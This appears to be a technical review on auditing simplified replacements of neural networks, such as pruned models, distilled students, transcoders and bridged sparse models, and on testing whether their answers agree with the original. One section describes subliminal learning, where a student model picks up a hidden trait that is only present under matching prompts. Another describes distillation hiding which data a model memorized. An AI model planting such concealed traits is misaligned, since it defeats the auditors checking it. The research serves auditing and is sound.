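In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned and fine-tuned a vision transformer, and also fine-tuned an unpruned copy as a control to separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then looked for a small circuit, a set of internal units that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other unit is held at its average value.

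After 70% of the weights were removed, the remaining weights split more cleanly into modules, and each circuit contained about a third as many weights as before. However, the circuits' share of the model's units rose slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8%. A reader has to interpret units, so the decisions had not become simpler.

A score for how well single neurons distinguish classes was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 in the pruned model, and 0.773 in the control, a copy that was only fine-tuned. Because fine-tuning alone lowered the score further, the drop in the pruned model is not evidence that pruning damaged the neurons.

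### Old feature labels on a pruned language model

Developers may prune a language model after someone has trained a sparse autoencoder on it and labelled the features. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied when the old autoencoder still works on the pruned model. They found that magnitude pruning does the most harm and that the middle layers are the most sensitive. They also warn that 5% of the features can behave incorrectly even when the average reconstruction score is 0.99. An auditor should therefore also check that individual features fire on the right inputs, and that switching one off still has the intended effect without affecting other concepts.

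Borobia and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their old autoencoders. When they used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the variance that an existing autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could barely predict text. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a pruned model works like the original.

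### Circuits for a single task

Researchers also prune a network temporarily to find the parts responsible for one behaviour. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) either keep each weight unchanged or set it to zero, and never fine-tune. One AlexNet channel they studied depended on 12,864 kernels (small grids of weights that each link two channels). A circuit of 13 kernels produced activations that correlated closely with the original channel's, and it is small enough to show in one diagram.

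For a language model, the target is usually a task defined by a collection of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if the pruned model performs nearly as well as the full model on prompts from that collection. This agreement covers only a narrow set of inputs and may not extend even to close variants of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants and reports that each variant's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs.

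Circuits for different tasks can also look the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that one method produced identical circuits for a logic task and a task about names in Gemma 2 models when the circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped very little, except those for two closely related tasks. An auditor who finds a circuit of a few heads and MLPs for one task should therefore check whether the same components also make up the circuits for other tasks.

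A more serious worry is that pruning can create a mechanism the original model doesn't use. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using small models trained with most of their weights at zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Each of Drori's prompts names two people and stops just before a "him" or "her" that should refer to the first person, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

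The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the pronoun to the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low enough error. Many of the resulting circuits had picked up the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 units for similar accuracy. Choosing which parts to delete is therefore a kind of training, even if the remaining weights don't change.

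Circuits can still contain information about the original. Zhang pruned the vision transformer without retraining it, then restored only the deleted weights that lay inside one class's original circuit. Pruning had reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring these weights brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, this method undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore showed where each class was vulnerable to pruning. But a circuit for alligators reveals little about how the model recognizes anything else, because the method fixes the rest of the network at its average.

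### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Fine-tuning can also remove a whole type of operation. Folding LayerNorm leaves its division in place, but an auditor can divide by a constant instead, as in the D-RASP translation:

(h − mean of h) / s̄ · α + β,

where s̄ is the average standard deviation over many tokens, and α and β are the learned scale and bias. Everything in this formula is linear apart from the added constant, so the auditor can then fold all of it away.

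Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found that making this change everywhere at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair, but that the model could adapt to it gradually. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the model normally for a while.
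2. Freeze the divisor in front of the first layer's MLP at its current average. Fine-tune until the loss settles, then do the same for the next layer's MLP, and so on.
3. Repeat this for the normalization that feeds the attention queries and keys, and then for the one that feeds the values, which is more sensitive.
4. Freeze the last divisor, just before the model computes its output scores.

An extra penalty during training keeps the vectors at different positions similar in size. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control copy of each model for the same number of steps without removing anything. The table shows the loss on the Pile, a large text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that don't occur in the fine-tuning data.

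| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.10. On text like the fine-tuning data, the models without LayerNorm still had lower loss than the originals, because the extra training helped more than the removal hurt. But on the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, against 2.44 for the original. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01), so a few sequences with catastrophic errors caused the difference. An auditor who tested only on typical text would have missed these errors.

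The main gain is in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the output scores. The method keeps the final divisor fixed, although removing the component would change it. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and one head contributed (3, 0) to it. Dividing each vector by its own length gives (0.6, 0.8) with the head and (0, 1) without it, so the head's true effect is (0.6, −0.2). With the divisor fixed at 5, the estimate is (0.6, 0), which misses the effect on the second coordinate.

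In GPT-2 Small, the average error of these estimates was 49% of the average true effect. It was 58% in the control and exactly 0 in the model without LayerNorm, where the divisor is constant. But exact estimates for the converted model don't measure the direct effects of heads in the original.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate in a test by Baroni and colleagues on 480 prompts about people's names. Activation patching copies an internal value from one prompt's run into another's and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for some of the errors, but the test result suggests those errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps.

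Removing LayerNorm also changed how the model works. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP that affect all the output scores about equally and help control the model's confidence. Replacing such a neuron's input with its average raised the original model's loss but made no difference in the converted model, which was overconfident. An auditor who studied only the converted model would conclude that these neurons do nothing. Heimersheim left open whether findings from the converted model would transfer to the original, and this finding does not.

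### Other conversions by fine-tuning

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned language models to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping the loss near a set target. A 7-billion-parameter model kept only 0.44% of its connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a copying task took 61 attention heads before fine-tuning and 9 after. Studying 9 heads is much easier, but it shows how the fine-tuned model copies text rather than how the original does, since the original spreads the work over many more heads.

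*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conversion for image models, with an exact stage followed by an inexact one. The conversion starts by giving the network six colour channels instead of three, so that its explanations can appear in colour. Each normalized colour value r gets a partner −r, and the old weight w becomes w/2 on r and −w/2 on −r, so the two contributions still add up to w·r.

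The next stage changes the function. Each weighted sum w·x becomes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x),

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the directions of the input and the weights agree. With B = 1 nothing changes. With B = 2, the sum shrinks unless the input resembles the weights. For w = (1, 0), the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 4) both give 3 in an ordinary network, but with B = 2 the second gives only 1.8. Arya and colleagues also remove all biases, then fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy.

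For any one image, the converted network's output is exactly a weighted sum of the pixel values, so an auditor can map how much each pixel contributed. To test the maps, the researchers arranged images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the pixels that contributed to a class were in the image of that class. Converting the classifier ResNet-18 raised this localization score from 21% to 88% and accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5%. When the researchers kept the biases, the localization score reached only 47%.

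Higher accuracy helps users, but it also means the converted model gives some different answers from the original. For a stronger version of ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, so the two models disagree on at least 3.6% of the test images. The exact stage alone would have kept every answer, but its maps are hard to interpret.

### Measuring the difference after retraining

Retraining a model's weights changes the function it computes, so an auditor has to measure how the retrained model differs from the original. Zhang measured this difference for the vision transformers using KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities. Fine-tuning on labelled images without pruning gave a divergence of 0.75 from the original model. Pruning 70% of the weights and then fine-tuning in the same way gave 0.72. When Zhang instead trained the pruned model to imitate the original's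 outputs, the divergence was 0.15.

An auditor who has to retrain should therefore train the simplified model to match the original's outputs where possible, and give a control copy of the original the same training without simplifying it. The comparison should include inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, since GPT-2 XL failed on such inputs. If a finding concerns an internal mechanism, the auditor should also repeat the key experiment on the original, for example by disabling the same neurons.

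## Training a readable replacement by distillation or transcoders

Pruning and fine-tuning start from the original model's weights, but an auditor can also train a new, more readable network to imitate the original. How closely the two networks match internally depends on what the training compares. Distillation compares only their outputs. Transcoders imitate the original one MLP at a time, and "bridges" tie a new network to the original at every layer.

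### Distillation

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new network is the student. The student can have any architecture, so an auditor can pick one that is easy to read. The auditor runs both networks on the same inputs and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k),

where p_k is the teacher's probability for answer k, q_k is the student's, and the sum covers all answers. If the teacher gives three answers the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student gives them (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is about 0.027. Developers often train the student on text or images that the teacher generates instead, which only requires samples of the teacher's output.

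Suppose an auditor distils the small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + 2·h2, using the squared difference as the loss because the output is a single number. All the training inputs have x1 ≥ |x2|, so y = 3·x1 − x2 on all of them. A student with the single neuron ReLU(3·x1 − x2) then has zero loss, although nothing in it corresponds to h1 or h2. At (1, 2), which is outside the training inputs, the student returns 1 and the original returns 3.

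Training on a wider range of inputs would correct that output, but it wouldn't make the student's internals match the teacher's. The loss measures only how the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, so two students with the same outputs have the same loss even if they compute those outputs differently. Training therefore doesn't produce a correspondence map between the student and the teacher.

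### Memorized images that a student no longer reveals

Distillation can remove evidence of what data the original model was trained on. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. To save time, developers distil this model, the teacher, into a student that needs only one step. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked whether an auditor who has only the student can find out which images the teacher was trained on.

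The teacher models trained on half of the images in each of three collections, and the other half was held back. Each teacher then generated 100,000 images from random noise. Student models with the same architecture as their teachers learned to turn the noise into the finished image in one step, without receiving any real training images.

The researchers applied three existing tests for memorized images:

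- SecMI adds noise to an image and measures how well the model predicts that noise.
- ReDiffuse reconstructs a noisy image several times and compares the average with the original image.
- GSA fine-tunes the model on an image and measures how much the weights change.

Images from the training set tend to give smaller errors and smaller changes. All three tests separated training images from held-out ones better than chance on the teachers, but did little better than chance on the students, even after the researchers tuned the tests for the students.

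Comparing whole collections of images did reveal a trace of the training data in the student's output. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew 400 images each from the student, the training half and the held-back half, and measured the distances between the sets. The student's images tended to be closer to the training half. A detector based on this difference was almost always right when a candidate collection contained only training images or only held-back ones, and it was about 92% accurate when just 30% of the collection came from the training set.

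The detector needs comparison images that come from the same source and that the developer is known not to have used. It can't determine whether the teacher trained on one particular image, so a negative result for that image on the student doesn't show that the teacher never trained on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that nobody can find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied when it occurs, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. Their experiment has four steps:

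1. A system prompt (a standing instruction) tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune the student on these answers, leaving out the prompt about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", to the student 100 times each and count the answers that name the animal.

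The student's fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The constant α scales the correction.

Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves. The table shows the percentage afterwards, for several ranks and system prompts. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts tell the model only that it is Qwen or ChatGPT and a helpful assistant.

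| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The effect is strong only at intermediate LoRA ranks and when the test prompt matches the fine-tuning prompt. It disappears when the researchers fine-tune all the weights instead of using LoRA. The best rank is 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. Gemma 3 picked up traits in this way, but Llama 3.1 did not.

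Nief and colleagues traced the effect to specific words in the prompt. When they applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the preference for cats or eagles. When they applied it everywhere else, nearly all of the preference disappeared. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who studied the numbers themselves and found that the trait passes through the few tokens that the teacher and student would predict differently. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

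The title's claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact is well supported for the open models in the study. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so it's unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA in those models.

An auditor therefore can't rule out an inherited trait by reading the student's training data or by testing the student under a single prompt. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 named wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt but in 1% under the Qwen prompt.

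### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a single MLP, which ties the replacement to the original at many points instead of only at the end. It receives the same input x as the MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

The list z has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. In the version that Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply to an image generator, training reduces

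(average of ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖²) / (variance of the MLP's output) + λ·(average of Σ z_i).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes feature activity so that only a few features are active on any one input. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A transcoder replaces the MLP, so an auditor can read off how strongly one feature feeds another. A sparse autoencoder leaves the MLP in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder's feature is hard to follow through the next MLP because it is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own activation function.

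Within each layer, however, a transcoder still learns only from outputs. The single neuron ReLU(3·x1 − x2) would count as a perfect transcoder for the small network on the inputs used above. Training does not limit the error on other inputs, although one can prove a bound for some transcoders.

Transcoders may also add less to the original neurons than their size suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and argues that many of their features are essentially the original neurons. One test compares how the outputs of a transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. In late layers, the transcoders matched the MLP's response less well than a small selection of the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. The neuron-like features alone scored almost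 the same as the full transcoder, while the other features explained little of the response in most layers. An auditor who wants to know how a layer reacts to small changes should therefore try its most active neurons before training a transcoder.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In ordinary transcoders, the same concept often appears in one layer after another, with each copy strengthening the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, avoid most of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the features there are

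a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of all layers up to ℓ write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ)·a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ)·a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ)·a^ℓ

Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, summed over the layers, plus a penalty of λ·tanh(c·‖w_i‖·a_i) for each feature. Here a_i is the feature's activity, w_i is the vector of all its output weights, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows when a very active feature becomes more active.

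Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1.

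Shorter paths can also misrepresent the original model. In the same example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer version left this out. If the original works that way, the cross-layer version is wrong about the mechanism even though its outputs fit. The training penalty probably encourages such shortcuts, because one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of separate features.

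### Replacing every MLP at once

Once every MLP has an imitation, an auditor can swap them all in, leave the attention steps unchanged, and run the resulting replacement model on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer language model and a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

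That figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text, because the researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was right and its confidence was below 80%. But the figure is for the small model, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

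Errors also build up from layer to layer. During training, each part of the transcoder receives the original model's residual stream, but in the replacement model it receives a stream that earlier parts have distorted. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP cuts an image into patches and adds a class token, an extra position whose final vector represents the whole image. The table gives the accuracy of a 12-layer version on two image datasets.

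| MLPs replaced | Positions replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Last five | All | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| All twelve | Class token only | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| All twelve | All | 51.1% | 68.9% |

The transcoder recovered about 90% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs on each collection, but replacing all the MLPs lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Ordinary transcoders lost slightly less, reaching 53.9% and 70.1%, so the cross-layer design didn't improve accuracy here. The two middle rows are also weaker evidence than they look, because two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on many images.

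*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time. The study used its own prompts about one kind of task, so this figure isn't comparable with the 50% on varied text that Ameisen and colleagues had filtered for difficulty. The relevant figure for an auditor is the agreement on the prompts being audited.

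### A local model that is exact on one prompt

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. Mazur and colleagues, who use the same approach for images, describe the construction as three substitutions. The auditor runs the original once on the chosen input, records its internal values, and then makes these changes:

- Each normalization step keeps the divisor it had on this input.
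- Each attention step keeps the attention weights it had on this input.
- Each MLP becomes TC(x) + ε, where ε is the recorded error MLP(x) − TC(x).

On that input, the local model's output is the same as the original's. The first attention step receives the same stream and uses the same attention weights as in the original, so it outputs the same vector. The first MLP's replacement then outputs TC(x) + MLP(x) − TC(x), which equals MLP(x). The stream entering the next layer therefore matches the original's, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

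A transcoder with random weights would also give an exact local model, because the error terms would add back the difference between its output and the original layer's. As with the random division of a neuron, exact outputs are not evidence that the parts are meaningful.

The local model is also exact only on the prompt it was built for. The neuron ReLU(3·x1 − x2) can again serve as a transcoder for the small network. At (1, 2) it returns 1 and the original returns 3, so adding an error term of 2 makes the local model exact there. At (2, 2) the transcoder and the original both return 4, but the local model still adds the old error and returns 6. An auditor who moves to a new prompt has to record new errors, attention weights and divisors.

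A local model can respond differently from the original even near the prompt it was built for. If x1 rises from 1 to 1.1 while x2 stays at 2, the original's output rises by 0.1 and the local model's by 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in their local models and making the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancy grew much worse over further layers.

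### Attribution graphs and their gaps

Because so much is frozen, the connections between features are linear. If feature s has activity a_s on the prompt and w is the total weight of all paths from s to feature t, then s contributes a_s·w to t's input. These contributions, together with those from the error terms and the prompt's tokens, add up exactly to t's input. An attribution graph shows them as arrows.

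In one example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these feed features that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of arrows. The researchers' default pruning removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

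Each prompt requires a new graph. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, rather than the whole image.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because the attention weights are fixed in advance. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation made many of their other graphs essentially useless.

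*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) bypasses attention. It uses sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at each layer and estimates how much each feature affects those in the next layer by any route. In a standard image classifier, circuits of these features preserved 94% of the score for the target class on average, compared with 61% for circuits of neurons. The graphs are simpler, but an auditor can't tell from them whether an effect passed through attention or an MLP.

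Error terms leave another gap, because they influence later features but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. They could see features linked to refusal at the end, but not what had activated them. The transcoder was probably trained on little text of this kind. Auditors often care most about such unusual inputs, and the replacement may match the original exactly on them mostly because the recorded errors are added back in.

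Attribution graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model. They have some predictive value, though. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

### Weight-sparse models and bridges

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the replacement readable down to its individual weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they train transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This sparsity makes their circuits much smaller than those of ordinary (dense) models with similar loss.

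One such circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another records its type. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a similar method. But the sparse model was trained from scratch, so it isn't a rewrite of any of them.

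Bridges are meant to connect the two. The researchers train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with a bridge before every attention step and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map that keeps only the largest values. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three comparisons at each bridge:

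1. The encoder's translation should match the sparse model's stream, and the decoder's should match the dense model's.
2. If the dense model runs up to the bridge and the sparse model takes over from there, the final probabilities should match those of the dense model alone.
3. The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model finishes.

Plain distillation compares only the two models' outputs. With bridges, the part of the sparse model after each bridge has to do the same job as the corresponding part of the dense model. Bridges also let an auditor translate a change to one unit of the sparse model into a change to the dense model. The match is still approximate. A four-layer model has four attention steps and four MLPs, which allows 256 mixtures of dense and sparse parts, and the training covers only mixtures that switch once between dense and sparse.

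The researchers tested the map on a four-layer dense model and two sparse models bridged to it. In one test, they gave the models code with a double-quoted string and selected the sparse model's unit that represents the type of quotation mark. They computed the change that would give this unit the value it has for a single quotation mark, translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's internal values. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

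In the other test, the code ended in "return True", so a new line should come next. The researchers changed a unit that tracks whether the line should end in a colon, as it would after "while True". The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

These results show that the bridges can find directions that matter to the dense model. They are weaker evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the researchers chose both units by hand and changed only one at a time. The researchers call the work preliminary.

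*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a readable rule that describes when a single weight matters. In sparse models, it finds one for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that have a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains weight-sparse models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of their weights are zero, so they are far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models.

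The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. OpenAI's researchers don't expect to be able to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Auditors could do that sooner, but the sparse model would have been compared with the original only on those inputs.

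## Testing agreement between the two models on sampled inputs

Rewrites that involve training rarely come with a proof of how far the new model departs from the original, so the auditor has to run both models on the same inputs and compare the results. Comparing accuracy scores is quickest, but two models can have equal scores and still disagree on many items. Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 test items right. If the rewritten model gets 60 of those 700 wrong and 60 of the other 300 right, it also scores 700, but the churn, the share of items on which exactly one model is correct, is 12%.

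Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, proposes a procedure with five parts:

1. Declare an equivalence margin before the test. This is the largest difference in accuracy that will still count as "the same", such as 2 percentage points.
2. Run both models on the same items and test whether the difference lies within the margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. State how many items the margin requires and how many the test used.
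5. Release both models' outputs on every item.

The outputs for a few thousand items take up a few megabytes, so they are easy to release. Without them, nobody else can calculate churn or repeat the test.

### Churn between compressed models and their originals

Singh collects 1,707 public comparisons between a quantized language model and its original, each on one task, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median net difference was 2.2 points. The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the quantized model missed 34 questions that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed. Ties like this are more likely on small tests, and the public comparisons aren't a random sample of quantized models.

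Newer quantization methods cause less churn, but the net difference still understates it by about the same factor. Median churn was 13.7% for older models that volunteers had quantized and 4.8% for a company's more recent releases. In both groups, median churn was about 5.2 times the median net difference.

Churn also leaves out problems that both models get wrong with different answers. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Averaged over five runs, the scores were 0.58 points apart and the churn was 17.7%, but the answers differed on 28.7% of the problems. An auditor who wants to predict the original model's answers needs this larger figure too.

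Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew different random samples and found that which method was more accurate depended on the sample in five of eight combinations of model and test. Many rewrites meant to make a network easier to read also depend on random choices, such as a transcoder's starting weights, so it is worth making and testing several versions.

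Singh's method applies to these rewrites because it needs only two models and a right-or-wrong score for each item. The churn rates don't carry over, so an auditor has to measure them for each pair of models. They can be much higher than for quantization. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that 2.5% of the CLIP image model's predictions changed when transcoders replaced the MLPs in the last two layers, and 35.2% changed when they replaced all twelve.

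Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it was about, so readers had no stated standard to judge the tests by and no way to repeat them. Five claims gave too little information for any numerical check. Ten of the other 11 had used enough items to test for a margin of 2 points, based on churn rates that Singh had to estimate from similar models.

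### Why finding no difference is not evidence of sameness

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are equally accurate and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. Suppose two models disagree on 6 of 50 items, and the original is right on 5 of the 6. The rewritten model scores 8 percentage points lower, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.22, which most researchers would report as "no significant difference".

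*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) used a test of this type to compare circuits with the full models they came from. Two circuits that researchers had built into a model passed, and four discovered in trained transformers failed. The failures are good evidence that those circuits behave differently from the full models. A pass is weaker evidence of agreement, because a circuit can also pass when the test has too few prompts. The test also compares only how often the circuit and the model outscore each other, so large differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

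To show that two models are close, the auditor has to start from the opposite assumption. Let Δ be the rewritten model's accuracy minus the original's, and let m be the margin. The method of two one-sided tests tries to reject two hypotheses:

Δ ≤ −m (the rewritten model is worse by at least the margin)

Δ ≥ +m (the rewritten model is better by at least the margin)

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. A shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for Δ and check that all of it lies between −m and +m. With n items, measured difference Δ and churn p, the interval is approximately

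Δ ± 1.645·√((p − Δ²)/n).

The table shows three possible results on 2,000 items, all with 12% churn and a margin of 2 points.

| Only the original is right | Only the rewritten model is right | Net difference (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 118 | −0.2 | −1.5 to +1.1 | Within the margin |
| 130 | 110 | −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.3 | Undecided |
| 170 | 70 | −5.0 | −6.3 to −3.7 | Outside the margin |

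With 130 and 110 items, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, and the equivalence test can't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. This is the most common outcome in Singh's collection, where about 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones show neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

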